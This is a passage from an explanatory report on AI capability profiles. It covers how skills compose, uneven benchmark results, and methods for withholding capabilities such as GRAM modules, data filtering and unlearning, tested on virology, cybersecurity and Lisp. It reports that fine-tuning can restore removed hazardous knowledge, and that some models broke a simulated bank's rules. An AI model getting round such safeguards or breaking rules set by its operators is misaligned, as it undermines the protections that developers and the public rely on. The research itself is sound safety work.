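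How hard it would be to produce such a profile deliberately depends on why the two abilities are correlated. If they rise together only because developers give newer models more of everything, different training could separate them. But one ability may be part of the other. If capability 2 is reading code and capability 3 is finding security holes in code, no model can have the profile {1, 3}, and only three of the four sets remain possible. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

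### Whether two capabilities combine

A profile that includes both A and B may not include doing A and then B. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests this with small models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Each simple skill takes the form of a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input while the model's weights stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

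When the researchers put two such skills together in front of the input, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, even though the models could nearly always perform each skill alone. When the researchers had a model apply the first skill, then gave it back its answer with the second skill, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. The second method gives the model more computation and lets it write down the intermediate result. Whether a model can combine two capabilities may therefore depend on the background conditions, even when each capability alone does not.

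Another of their experiments is a bigger problem for profiles. They trained a skill alongside one version of its partner, and on the smallest model the pair reached a median accuracy of 98%. Then they replaced that version of the partner with others trained separately. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but the pair's median accuracy fell to 12.7%. Any profile would have the same entry for the original partner and its replacements, so it couldn't have predicted the drop.

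These skills were add-ons to finished models, and ordinary capabilities probably combine better. In the same experiments, the add-ons usually combined perfectly with operations that the models had learned earlier and had practised alongside them. But even ordinary capabilities do not always combine. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model gets a combination wrong when it can do every step separately. For Llama 3 models, this share fell from 72% at 1 billion weights to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Models that reason step by step still made such errors in some cases. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that showing open models examples of the separate skills could make them worse at the combined task, because they had trouble recognising which skill belonged to which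 step.

If the profile listed combinations of capabilities as separate entries, testers could cover only a few of the longer chains, because 18 capabilities have 306 ordered pairs and 4,896 ordered triples.

### From basic capabilities to work as an agent

An agent has to combine its capabilities over many steps. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (October 2026), Guo, Xu and colleagues measured how well a profile predicts the result. They gave 15 models two profiles each. The first covers seven basic capabilities, which they measured with ordinary benchmarks: understanding the task, selecting information, using knowledge, integrating context, reasoning, keeping to a required format, and judging whether one's own answer is right. The second covers seven operations, which they scored from records of the models serving simulated bank customers. These include planning,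 choosing actions, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop.

They then predicted each model's average score on the banking tasks with a formula fitted only to models from other families. The measure of success was

Q² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction)/(squared errors of guessing the average),

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. The basic capabilities gave 0.38, the operations 0.70 and both together 0.73.

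The seven basic capabilities helped predict how well a model would do as an agent, but left much unexplained. Gemini 3.1 Pro had good scores for reasoning and integrating context, yet its overall score for the operations was 54.8, almost 14 points below what its basic profile predicted. Claude Fable 5 scored eight points above its prediction. When Guo and colleagues had three of the models continue from the same point in a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules most often, and a reminder to check the requirements made little difference. Some of the gap between predicted and actual scores may therefore come from propensities rather than capabilities.

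The operations have an advantage partly because Guo and colleagues scored them from the same conversations that produced the task scores, so a model that left out a required action could lose points on both. A fairer test would use operation scores from one kind of work to predict results in another, but the study covers only banking. The exact figures are also uncertain because there are only 15 models and at least seven predictors.

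### Why a model can do hard things and fail easy ones

A strong general factor is compatible with the uneven profiles that people notice when they use these models. For example, if three models have levels (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 4) on two abilities, the abilities are perfectly correlated, because each model is one level above the last in both. Yet every model is three levels better at the first ability than at the second. Correlations measure how models differ from one another, so they can be high even when each model's own profile is uneven.

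*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers at Google DeepMind did most of the work on it. It has 136 families of four closely related questions. The best current models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues also counted how often a model answered all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of families, Gemini 4 Carbon for 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%.

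The questions are a little harder than the title suggests. Individual people, working without calculators, got 90.8% of the main questions right, so the best models made fewer mistakes than a typical person. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right, which makes models look worse and people look better than a neutral selection would.

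People and models get different kinds of question wrong. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and models' accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. This explains much of why models fail questions that people find easy, because people call a task easy when it demands little of them, and sighted people have a high level of visual ability. A picture question may demand more visual ability than a model has even if it demands almost no knowledge or reasoning.

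Strong reasoning didn't make up for the weakness. When Kelly and colleagues had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its score for getting whole families right fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. This is the weakest-link case, since extra reasoning is of little use if the model has misread the picture.

Other failures have nothing to do with vision. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a detail the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Performance can also be uneven within one subject. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, by now an older model, chose the right mechanism for a future scientific advance 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly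 predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". The low score could partly reflect the questions, since some of those events may have been impossible to foresee. A profile with one entry for science would combine the two results.

Kelly and colleagues argue that many of the failures on their benchmark come from inconsistency, and that the models have the underlying capability. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and most families with any failures had just one problem question. Inconsistency is clearly important for weaker models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would make at least one mistake in four attempts on 47% of the questions, but fail all four on only 16%.

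The strongest model, however, usually fails a question every time if it fails it at all. GPT-6.2 Astra would make at least one mistake in four attempts on 2.5% of the questions and fail all four on 2.1%. Different models also tend to fail the same question in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and had little trouble with the other three, although the researchers had checked that all four followed the same logic. That version probably requires something the others don't. If so, the models may lack an ability narrower than "spatial reasoning" that nobody has named yet.

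## Training a model to have a chosen profile

Ordinary training gives a model an uneven profile that nobody chose. A developer who wants to choose the profile needs a training target, so Roland and colleagues use a dataset to represent each capability. Their training method is gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The main alternatives are filtering the training text and unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model.

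### A retain set, a forget set and a budget

The experiments on real data use five datasets: (1) general text, (2) virology, (3) cybersecurity, (4) nuclear physics and (5) Lisp code. Lisp stands in for a company's private code because it is rare. For a biosecurity laboratory with the profile {1, 2}, the retain set is {2} and the forget set is {3, 4, 5}, so its model should have a low loss on new general and virology texts and a high loss on new texts from the other three datasets.

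Producing the models for all the profiles must also take no more computation than one ordinary training run on all the text. Without this limit, the developer could simply train a separate model for each profile.

Roland and colleagues classify texts as virology by their source. The virology dataset consists of papers from Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical research. Web pages count as general text, and although Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from the general code, they don't describe removing virology from the web pages. A model that is supposed to lack virology may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of text about viruses.

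### The compute ratio

Losses on different datasets are hard to compare, because a small gap can correspond to a lot of training on one dataset and much less on another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They first train a reference model of the same size on all the text. The compute ratio of a model M on dataset Dᵢ is then

CR(M, Dᵢ) = Lᵢ⁻¹(ℓ(M, Dᵢ)) / Lᵢ⁻¹(ℓ(M_ref, Dᵢ)).

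Here ℓ(M, Dᵢ) is model M's loss on new texts from the dataset, and Lᵢ(s) is the reference model's loss after s training steps. The inverse, Lᵢ⁻¹, takes a loss and returns the step at which the reference model reached it. Suppose the reference model trained for 10,000 steps, and M's loss on virology equals the reference model's loss at step 6,000. Then the compute ratio is 6,000/10,000 = 0.6.

To get the inverse, the researchers measure the reference model's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve

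Lᵢ(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), so that Lᵢ⁻¹(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

If s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the final loss is 2.50, the loss at step 6,000 is 2.63. The last 40% of training therefore lowers the loss by only 0.13. On a dataset where α is 0.2, the same two losses would give a ratio of about 0.77 instead of 0.6.

Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on general text and the retain set, and 0 on the forget set. No useful model will reach 0, because a model that has learned English from general text can predict many of the words in a virology paper. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts the text better than the reference model did at the end of its training.

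### GRAM step by step

Training calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss on a batch of text. Normally every weight changes after every batch, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network. GRAM makes most of these changes in weights that the developer can later switch off.

Almost all language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. One part of each block combines information from different tokens, and another, the feed-forward part, processes each token separately. GRAM works as follows:

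1. The developer adds small modules to the feed-forward part of every block, one for each restricted capability. The rest of the network is the core. In the main experiment the core has about 800 million weights and each capability's modules have 49 million.
2. On a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. In 20% of these batches, one randomly chosen module also takes part and learns, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.
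3. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The virology module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from about half of such batches. The other modules take no part.
4. When somebody uses the model, its profile determines which modules are on. Switching a module off removes its contribution, and the developer can also delete its weights.

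In symbols, the output of the feed-forward part is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core's feed-forward part, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 for on or 0 for off. For the profile {1, 2} the sum is E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in).

Anthropic's summary for general readers simplifies step 3 by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text. Developers can choose how often to freeze them. Letting these weights learn from restricted topics makes the model better at what it should keep, but also at what it should lack. In tests on children's stories, the average compute ratio was 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on forgotten ones when the general weights never learned from the restricted topics. The ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89 when the weights always learned from them.

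A developer can also turn a module partly on by setting mᵢ between 0 and 1. In the 800-million-weight models, the ratio for a capability rose steadily as its module went from off to fully on, while the ratio for general text hardly changed. A GRAM profile can therefore be either a set of capabilities or a list of their levels, though the levels measure loss rather than task difficulty.

### Children's stories

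The first experiment used two million short stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four of the topics served as the restricted capabilities: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Roland and colleagues trained a small GRAM model with 26 million weights and compared it with five filtered models. They trained one filtered model on only the other 44 topics, and each of the remaining four on those 44 plus one restricted topic.

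GRAM's average ratio was 0.95 on retained topics and 0.77 on forgotten topics, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. One prompt began a story about a boy called Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring sound. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

The results differ greatly between topics, which the averages don't show. In Roland and colleagues' detailed figures, switching on the deadlines module raised the ratio for that topic from 0.61 to 0.97, but the module for bygone eras raised its ratio only from 0.90 to 0.93. Filtering separated bygone eras somewhat better, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.96. Stories set in the past probably share most of their words and plots with other stories, so a module had little to store.

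The method also worked with more topics. As the number of restricted topics rose from 4 to 20, the ratio stayed at about 0.9 on retained topics and between 0.65 and 0.74 on forgotten ones.

### Four specialist domains

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of the four specialist domains, so each domain made up about 0.25% of the total. The general text included ordinary scientific papers, which gave every model practice with citations and section headings, so differences between models should reflect subject matter rather than format.

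Roland and colleagues also tested two alternatives to filtering. In the first, they trained a model on general text only, froze its weights and then trained a small add-on for each domain. The add-ons use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two much thinner tables to a large table of weights. The second, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, starts with a model trained on everything and trains it further to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens on text from the domains to be forgotten.

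The table gives compute ratios averaged over five profiles: general text alone, and general text plus each of the four domains in turn. The last column gives the ratio on forgotten domains after a brief attempt to restore them by fine-tuning.

| Method | General text | Retained | Forgotten | Forgotten, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
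| LoRA add-ons | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each forgotten domain, or 1.3% of what the reference model was trained on. They made up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the best result. MaxEnt had the lowest ratio on forgotten domains before fine-tuning and by far the highest afterwards, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights. GRAM recovered a little more than the filtered models.

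GRAM's lead over filtering on retained domains is probably not a real advantage. The reference model mixed general and specialist text within each update to the weights, while the other models of this size used only one kind per update. In a check on smaller models, using one kind per update lowered the ratio on specialist domains to 0.76, even for a model trained on everything. Roland and colleagues compensated for this in GRAM by drawing specialist text three or four times as often, but they describe no such correction for the filtered models. They suggest instead that GRAM leads because learning about one specialist domain helps with the others.

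As with the stories, forgetting was uneven. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp looks unlike other programming languages, so a model learns little about it from general code. Cybersecurity papers discuss networks and operating systems, which general text also covers. With the cybersecurity module off, the model would still predict such papers as well as the reference model did three quarters of the way through its training.

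### Several modules at once

Four modules allow 16 possible profiles, but during this training no more than one module was on at a time. To see whether the modules would work together, Roland and colleagues switched on all four. The ratio for virology fell slightly, from 0.99 with its module alone to 0.95, and the ratio for general text from 0.96 to 0.90. The LoRA add-ons interfered with one another much more. With all four active, the ratio for virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and the ratio for general text from 0.95 to 0.76.

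This is some evidence that one training run gives 16 profiles, but the reported results cover only the six with no modules, one module, or all four, and leave out the ten with two or three. The test also measured loss on each domain separately, so it can't show whether a model with both the virology and cybersecurity modules could do a task that needs both, such as securing a virus laboratory's computers.

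### Missing labels

GRAM and filtering both depend on labels that show which texts belong to which domain. For real training data, many labels will be missing or wrong. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half of the labels at random and trained models with 400 million weights. A filter can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled, so the filtered model learned from unlabelled papers as if they were general text. With GRAM, the core and all the modules were active for each unlabelled text, and all of them learned from it.

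With every module off, GRAM's average ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA (lower is better). On general text, where higher is better, its ratio was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

The likely explanation is an effect researchers call absorption. Training on the labelled papers first makes the virology module good at predicting virology. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, that module already contributes much of the prediction, so more of the learning takes place there and less in the core.

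Briefly fine-tuning the models to try to restore the forgotten domains removed much of GRAM's advantage over filtering. GRAM's ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.76, while filtering's stayed at 0.85. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A classifier might consistently miss virology written in an unusual style, which would leave the module with few labelled examples of that style to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future work.

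### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the training text in proportion to the number of weights. The table shows compute ratios on the three forgotten domains for models that retain virology.

| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
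| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both removed more as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. More of what a large model learns from a specialist paper is specific to the subject and can't be learned from general text.

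The improvement in the last two columns is partly due to the test's design, which gives the attacker half a million tokens per domain at every model size. That is about 22% of the text the reference model was trained on in that domain for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who wanted to restore a large model would presumably collect more text. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each.

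Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, even though the compute ratio falls. The 5-billion-weight model is far behind a reference model of its own size, but it predicts the forgotten texts better than the 50-million-weight model does. This matters a lot for access control, because a dangerous task requires some fixed level of ability, regardless of what a reference model could do.

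### Filtering by document and by token

Filtering the training data is the simplest way to shape a profile, and some developers already do it. In documentation quoted by Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the data for an open-weights model, using the filters it had used for GPT-4o. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* complains that none of the developers who reported such filtering had described their methods, how much text they removed or how this affected capabilities.

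Filters usually remove whole documents, which wastes text. The classifier for hazardous biology in EleutherAI's study caught 98% of the relevant documents, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that its precision was only 44%, so 56 of every 100 documents it removed were harmless.

Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless substitute for removing a dangerous subject. Only about 23% of the documents in their training text contained no medical tokens, and in the documents their document filter removed, only about half the tokens were medical. A document filter must therefore either keep many medical passages or discard a lot of other text.

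To build their token filter, they started with an existing model, Gemma 2, and found about 600 patterns in its internal activity that respond to medical content. They used these patterns to label tokens in 128,000 documents, then trained a much smaller classifier on the labels to process the rest of the text with less compute. The classifier looks at the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security.

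The experiments used the labels in two ways. Masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal does the same, except that it replaces each medical token in the input with a special marker. At the same loss on medical text, both methods harmed the model's performance on biology less than filtering out whole documents did.

Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering the training data slows a model's learning of medical text. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and plotted their loss on medical text against the computing power used in training. They then trained a filtered model with computing power C_f and used the plot to estimate the computing power, C_b, that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f/C_b. It grew with the size of the model, and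 for the 1.8-billion-weight models it was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because a slowdown that large seems to lie on an extension of the line, beyond the measured models. If training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, computing power grows with the square of the model's size, so the smallest unfiltered model used about 1/900 of the largest one's computing power ((1.8 billion/61 million)² is about 900).

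The figure is also not comparable with Roland and colleagues' results. Their largest filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.42, which corresponds to a slowdown of only 2.4. They compared that model with earlier stages of one training run, while Rathi and Radford used smaller, fully trained models for comparison. Roland and colleagues removed only the specialist datasets, whereas Rathi and Radford searched all of their training text for medical content. The tests differed too, because Rathi and Radford removed most non-medical tokens, and Roland and colleagues averaged the loss over every word in a paper, including "the" and "of".

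Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on two sets of medical exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in non-biomedical subjects hardly changed. Token filtering also made free-form answers to medical questions far less accurate. When asked how adults get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### Reserving part of the network

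Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a method that confines knowledge to part of an ordinary network. It is a forerunner of GRAM, and two of the researchers, Alex Cloud and Cem Anil, worked on both. The developer reserves a small share of the existing weights in each block for the knowledge to be removed, rather than adding modules.

Training on texts labelled as the target subject changes only the reserved weights. The reserved weights are switched off during training on texts labelled as general, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled texts can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

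In the main test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that had trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It did better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but worse than the weakly filtered one.

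Another experiment measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network when labels are missing. The researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, deleting the reserved weights left the model only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Filtering would have removed only the labelled Spanish, so the unlabelled text would have had its full effect. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though these models are all tiny by current standards.

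### Unlearning after training

Unlearning appeals to developers because it works on a model they already have. One well-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model so that its internal activity on text about the unwanted subject points in a random direction, while its activity on other text stays the same.

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) describe a newer method in *SCALPEL*. It defines a capability by a set of questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, rather than by a set of texts, which is closer to the informal definition of a capability. To remove translation, for example, they train a small LoRA add-on to narrow the gap between the probabilities of "bonjour" and "adios" as the French for "hello". Another term in the training limits the add-on's effect on general text. They tested this on a Llama model with one billion weights for translation, moral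 reasoning and three other capabilities.

The drawback is that failing to prefer the right answer is weak evidence that an ability is gone. Fu and colleagues' loss, log p(right) − log p(wrong), keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, so taken literally it rewards a model for preferring the wrong answer. A model that reliably did this could still tell the two apart, like the model that adds one to every total.

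### Cost, side effects and durability

For five profiles, filtering takes five full training runs and produces five models to store and run. GRAM and LoRA take the computing power of one run and need one stored model, since a profile is a choice of modules or add-ons. MaxEnt takes one full run plus a short round of training for each profile. Like filtering, it produces a separate model for each profile.

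Confining knowledge slows general learning a little. Shilov and colleagues' model did as well on general subjects as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power. GRAM's ratio of 0.96 on general text implies a similar slowdown. For the largest models, even 5% of a training run is very expensive. Token filtering made Rathi and Radford's models slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

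Filtering can also change how a model responds to later training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many others. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. So a model doesn't need to know medicine to recognise a medical question, but the filtering method affects how well it learns to do so.

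Unlearning does worst on durability. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology until each matched the biology loss of a model trained on all the data. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the one trained with their own method needed 92 million each. The original training text had about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the developer had to reverse strict filtering or their method. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, compared with RMU, restoring medical capability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

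If a little fine-tuning restores the loss in these tests, the capability was probably latent, as with MaxEnt. If restoring it takes nearly as much text as the original training, the model is probably learning the subject again.

### Limits and responses

The most basic limit of both filtering and GRAM is that some capabilities may be too entangled for any method to separate. Virology depends on general biology, so removing enough biology to disable virology may leave a model that is useless to a medical student. The small gap for bygone eras and the high ratio for cybersecurity are mild cases of the same problem.

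It is also unclear how GRAM would work in a commercial model. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights and has had only pretraining. Roland and colleagues don't know whether training a model to follow instructions, or training it on human feedback, would preserve the separation between modules or weaken it. For instance, training on a conversation about vaccines could easily teach the core some virology, unless the developer also labelled and routed the data for this later stage. They also measured only loss, and a high loss may not mean that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

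Even so, the method soon entered the debate about open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. In a statement published in late July 2026, Anthropic rejected a general ban on such models and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. According to AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's statement cited GRAM as a promising way to make open models safer. A developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing the weights, so users could not switch them back on.

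When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their results on the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether GRAM would still help once models can work out missing knowledge or learn it while in use. The reply was that it would, because an attacker who wanted help with a weapon would have to supply the model with a large amount of virology, which takes computing power and gives the developer a chance to notice. The developer has that chance only if it runs the model and can see what users send. With open weights, the attacker runs the model, so the only remaining obstacle is the extra computing power needed.

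## Whether a model that lacks the data lacks the ability

The reply on LessWrong assumes that a model without its virology module can't do virology until somebody supplies the missing knowledge. But Roland and colleagues measured only how badly such a model predicts virology papers. To conclude from a high loss on texts about a subject that a model can't do a type of task, a developer needs three premises:

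1. The texts represent the task type, so a model needs what they contain to do the task.
2. Loss on the texts tracks success at the task.
3. The model has no other route to the ability.

### Virology papers and virology tasks

The first premise is doubtful for any subject as broad as virology. EleutherAI trained models without certain biology texts and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Its six categories include bioterrorism and the viruses that researchers use to carry genes into cells. A model could learn a fair amount about bioterrorism from newspapers without seeing a virology paper. The questions test only factual knowledge, and EleutherAI points out that a real threat may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

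A task type also draws on many subjects. One of the five tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was measuring small volumes of liquid. Almost any work in biology or chemistry involves this, so a model trained without virology papers could probably still explain how to do it.

Even with well-chosen texts, the average loss can be misleading, because few of the words in a paper depend on knowledge of its subject. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module and compared the loss token by token, it rose mostly on a small number of specialist tokens. Suppose a paper has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 state facts about a virus. If a model loses those facts and its probability for each of the 20 tokens drops from 50% to 1%, its loss on each rises by ln 50 ≈ 3.9, but its average loss over the whole paper rises by only 20 × 3.9/1,000 ≈ 0.08. A second model might know all the facts but be unused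 to the way virologists write, and so give every token a probability about 7.5% lower. Its average loss would also rise by about 0.08. The researchers reduced this problem by training every model on other scientific papers, but the average alone is not enough to tell the two models apart.

### How well loss predicts success

For the second premise, Roland and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that loss strongly predicts success at tasks. One of these, by Gadre and colleagues, covered 46 tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed its results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

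The 39% figure makes the second premise look weaker than it is. To claim that a model lacks an ability, we need only show that models with a high loss fail, and they can fail even on tasks where performance later jumps suddenly. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes tasks on which accuracy stays at chance until the loss falls to a certain level, and a model whose loss is above that level would lack the ability. Tasks with no trend, or with a trend in the wrong direction, are a problem for the premise, since a model with a high loss may do them as well as any other model.

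The text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. When they measured loss on C4, models trained on either collection did equally well at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 did much better at HellaSwag, even when their loss was higher. A high loss on code is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks common sense, but it's much less clear whether a high loss on virology papers is good evidence that a model can't help with a virology experiment.

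The link between loss and success is strongest when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determine how loss on one set of texts relates to loss on another or on a task, while model size, tokenizer and even architecture make little difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities.

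Filtering deliberately breaks that condition. Suppose ordinary models begin to answer virology questions correctly once their loss on virology papers falls below 2.6. A filtered model with a loss of 2.8 might still have learned many of the answers from web pages, and its loss might be higher only because it is worse at predicting how virologists write. The threshold of 2.6 came from models that learned the facts and the style together, so it may not apply to the filtered model.

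Two studies support the premise more strongly for average accuracy than for accuracy on single tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss, all the models fell on a single curve. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight models with 150 million weights. The seven with improved training all had higher average accuracy than the ordinary one, which scored 41.0%, but the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. At this size, a 0.05 difference in loss corresponded to a difference of only one or two percentage points in accuracy.

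*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict a model's accuracy on each benchmark after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 5.9 percentage points when predicting from loss, 5.5 from the amount of computation and 2.4 from measures specific to the task. General loss was therefore no more useful than knowing how long the model had trained. Chemistry is another exception. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that pretraining loss alone did not reliably predict performance on those tasks, and suggested regularly testing models on a small sample of the task itself.

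A model can even lose an ability without any visible change in its loss. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a tiny model (11.5 million weights) on web text. After 925 steps it correctly continued sentences like "Sue cried because" with "she" 94% of the time. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. It now tended to predict "he", the more common pronoun, and the loss curve showed no sign of the change. The collapse did not occur in public models with at least 410 million weights. The worrying case for safety is the reverse, where loss is high but the ability remains. The cause would be similar, since one ability may affect only a few tokens among millions.

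The most relevant evidence comes from developers who filtered a model's training data and then tested the model on tasks. Masking medical tokens in training raises a model's loss on medical text almost by design, so Rathi and Radford also tested whether their models could answer medical questions. Their largest token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exams, and the answers they wrote in their own words were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering, which raised the loss less, also harmed these answers less. So in this case ability fell as loss rose. But the models had only 1.8 billion weights, and the token-filtered models' answers were also four times less relevant and coherent, so some of the failure may have been a general inability to write about medicine.

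### Why researchers still use loss

Researchers who rely on loss have good practical reasons. One is that they can compare it across models, even models from different developers. The usual loss per token doesn't quite allow this, because each developer splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same text of 4,000 bytes. Model A splits it into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.5, and model B into 800 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. B looks worse, but its total loss is 2,400, against 2,500 for A. Dividing by the length of the text corrects the comparison:

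bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

This gives about 0.90 for A and 0.87 for B, so B is the better predictor.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. As a first step, Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished text from OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An ordinary benchmark could hardly have tracked this progress over four years, because early models would have failed nearly all of it or recent ones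 would have solved nearly all of it.

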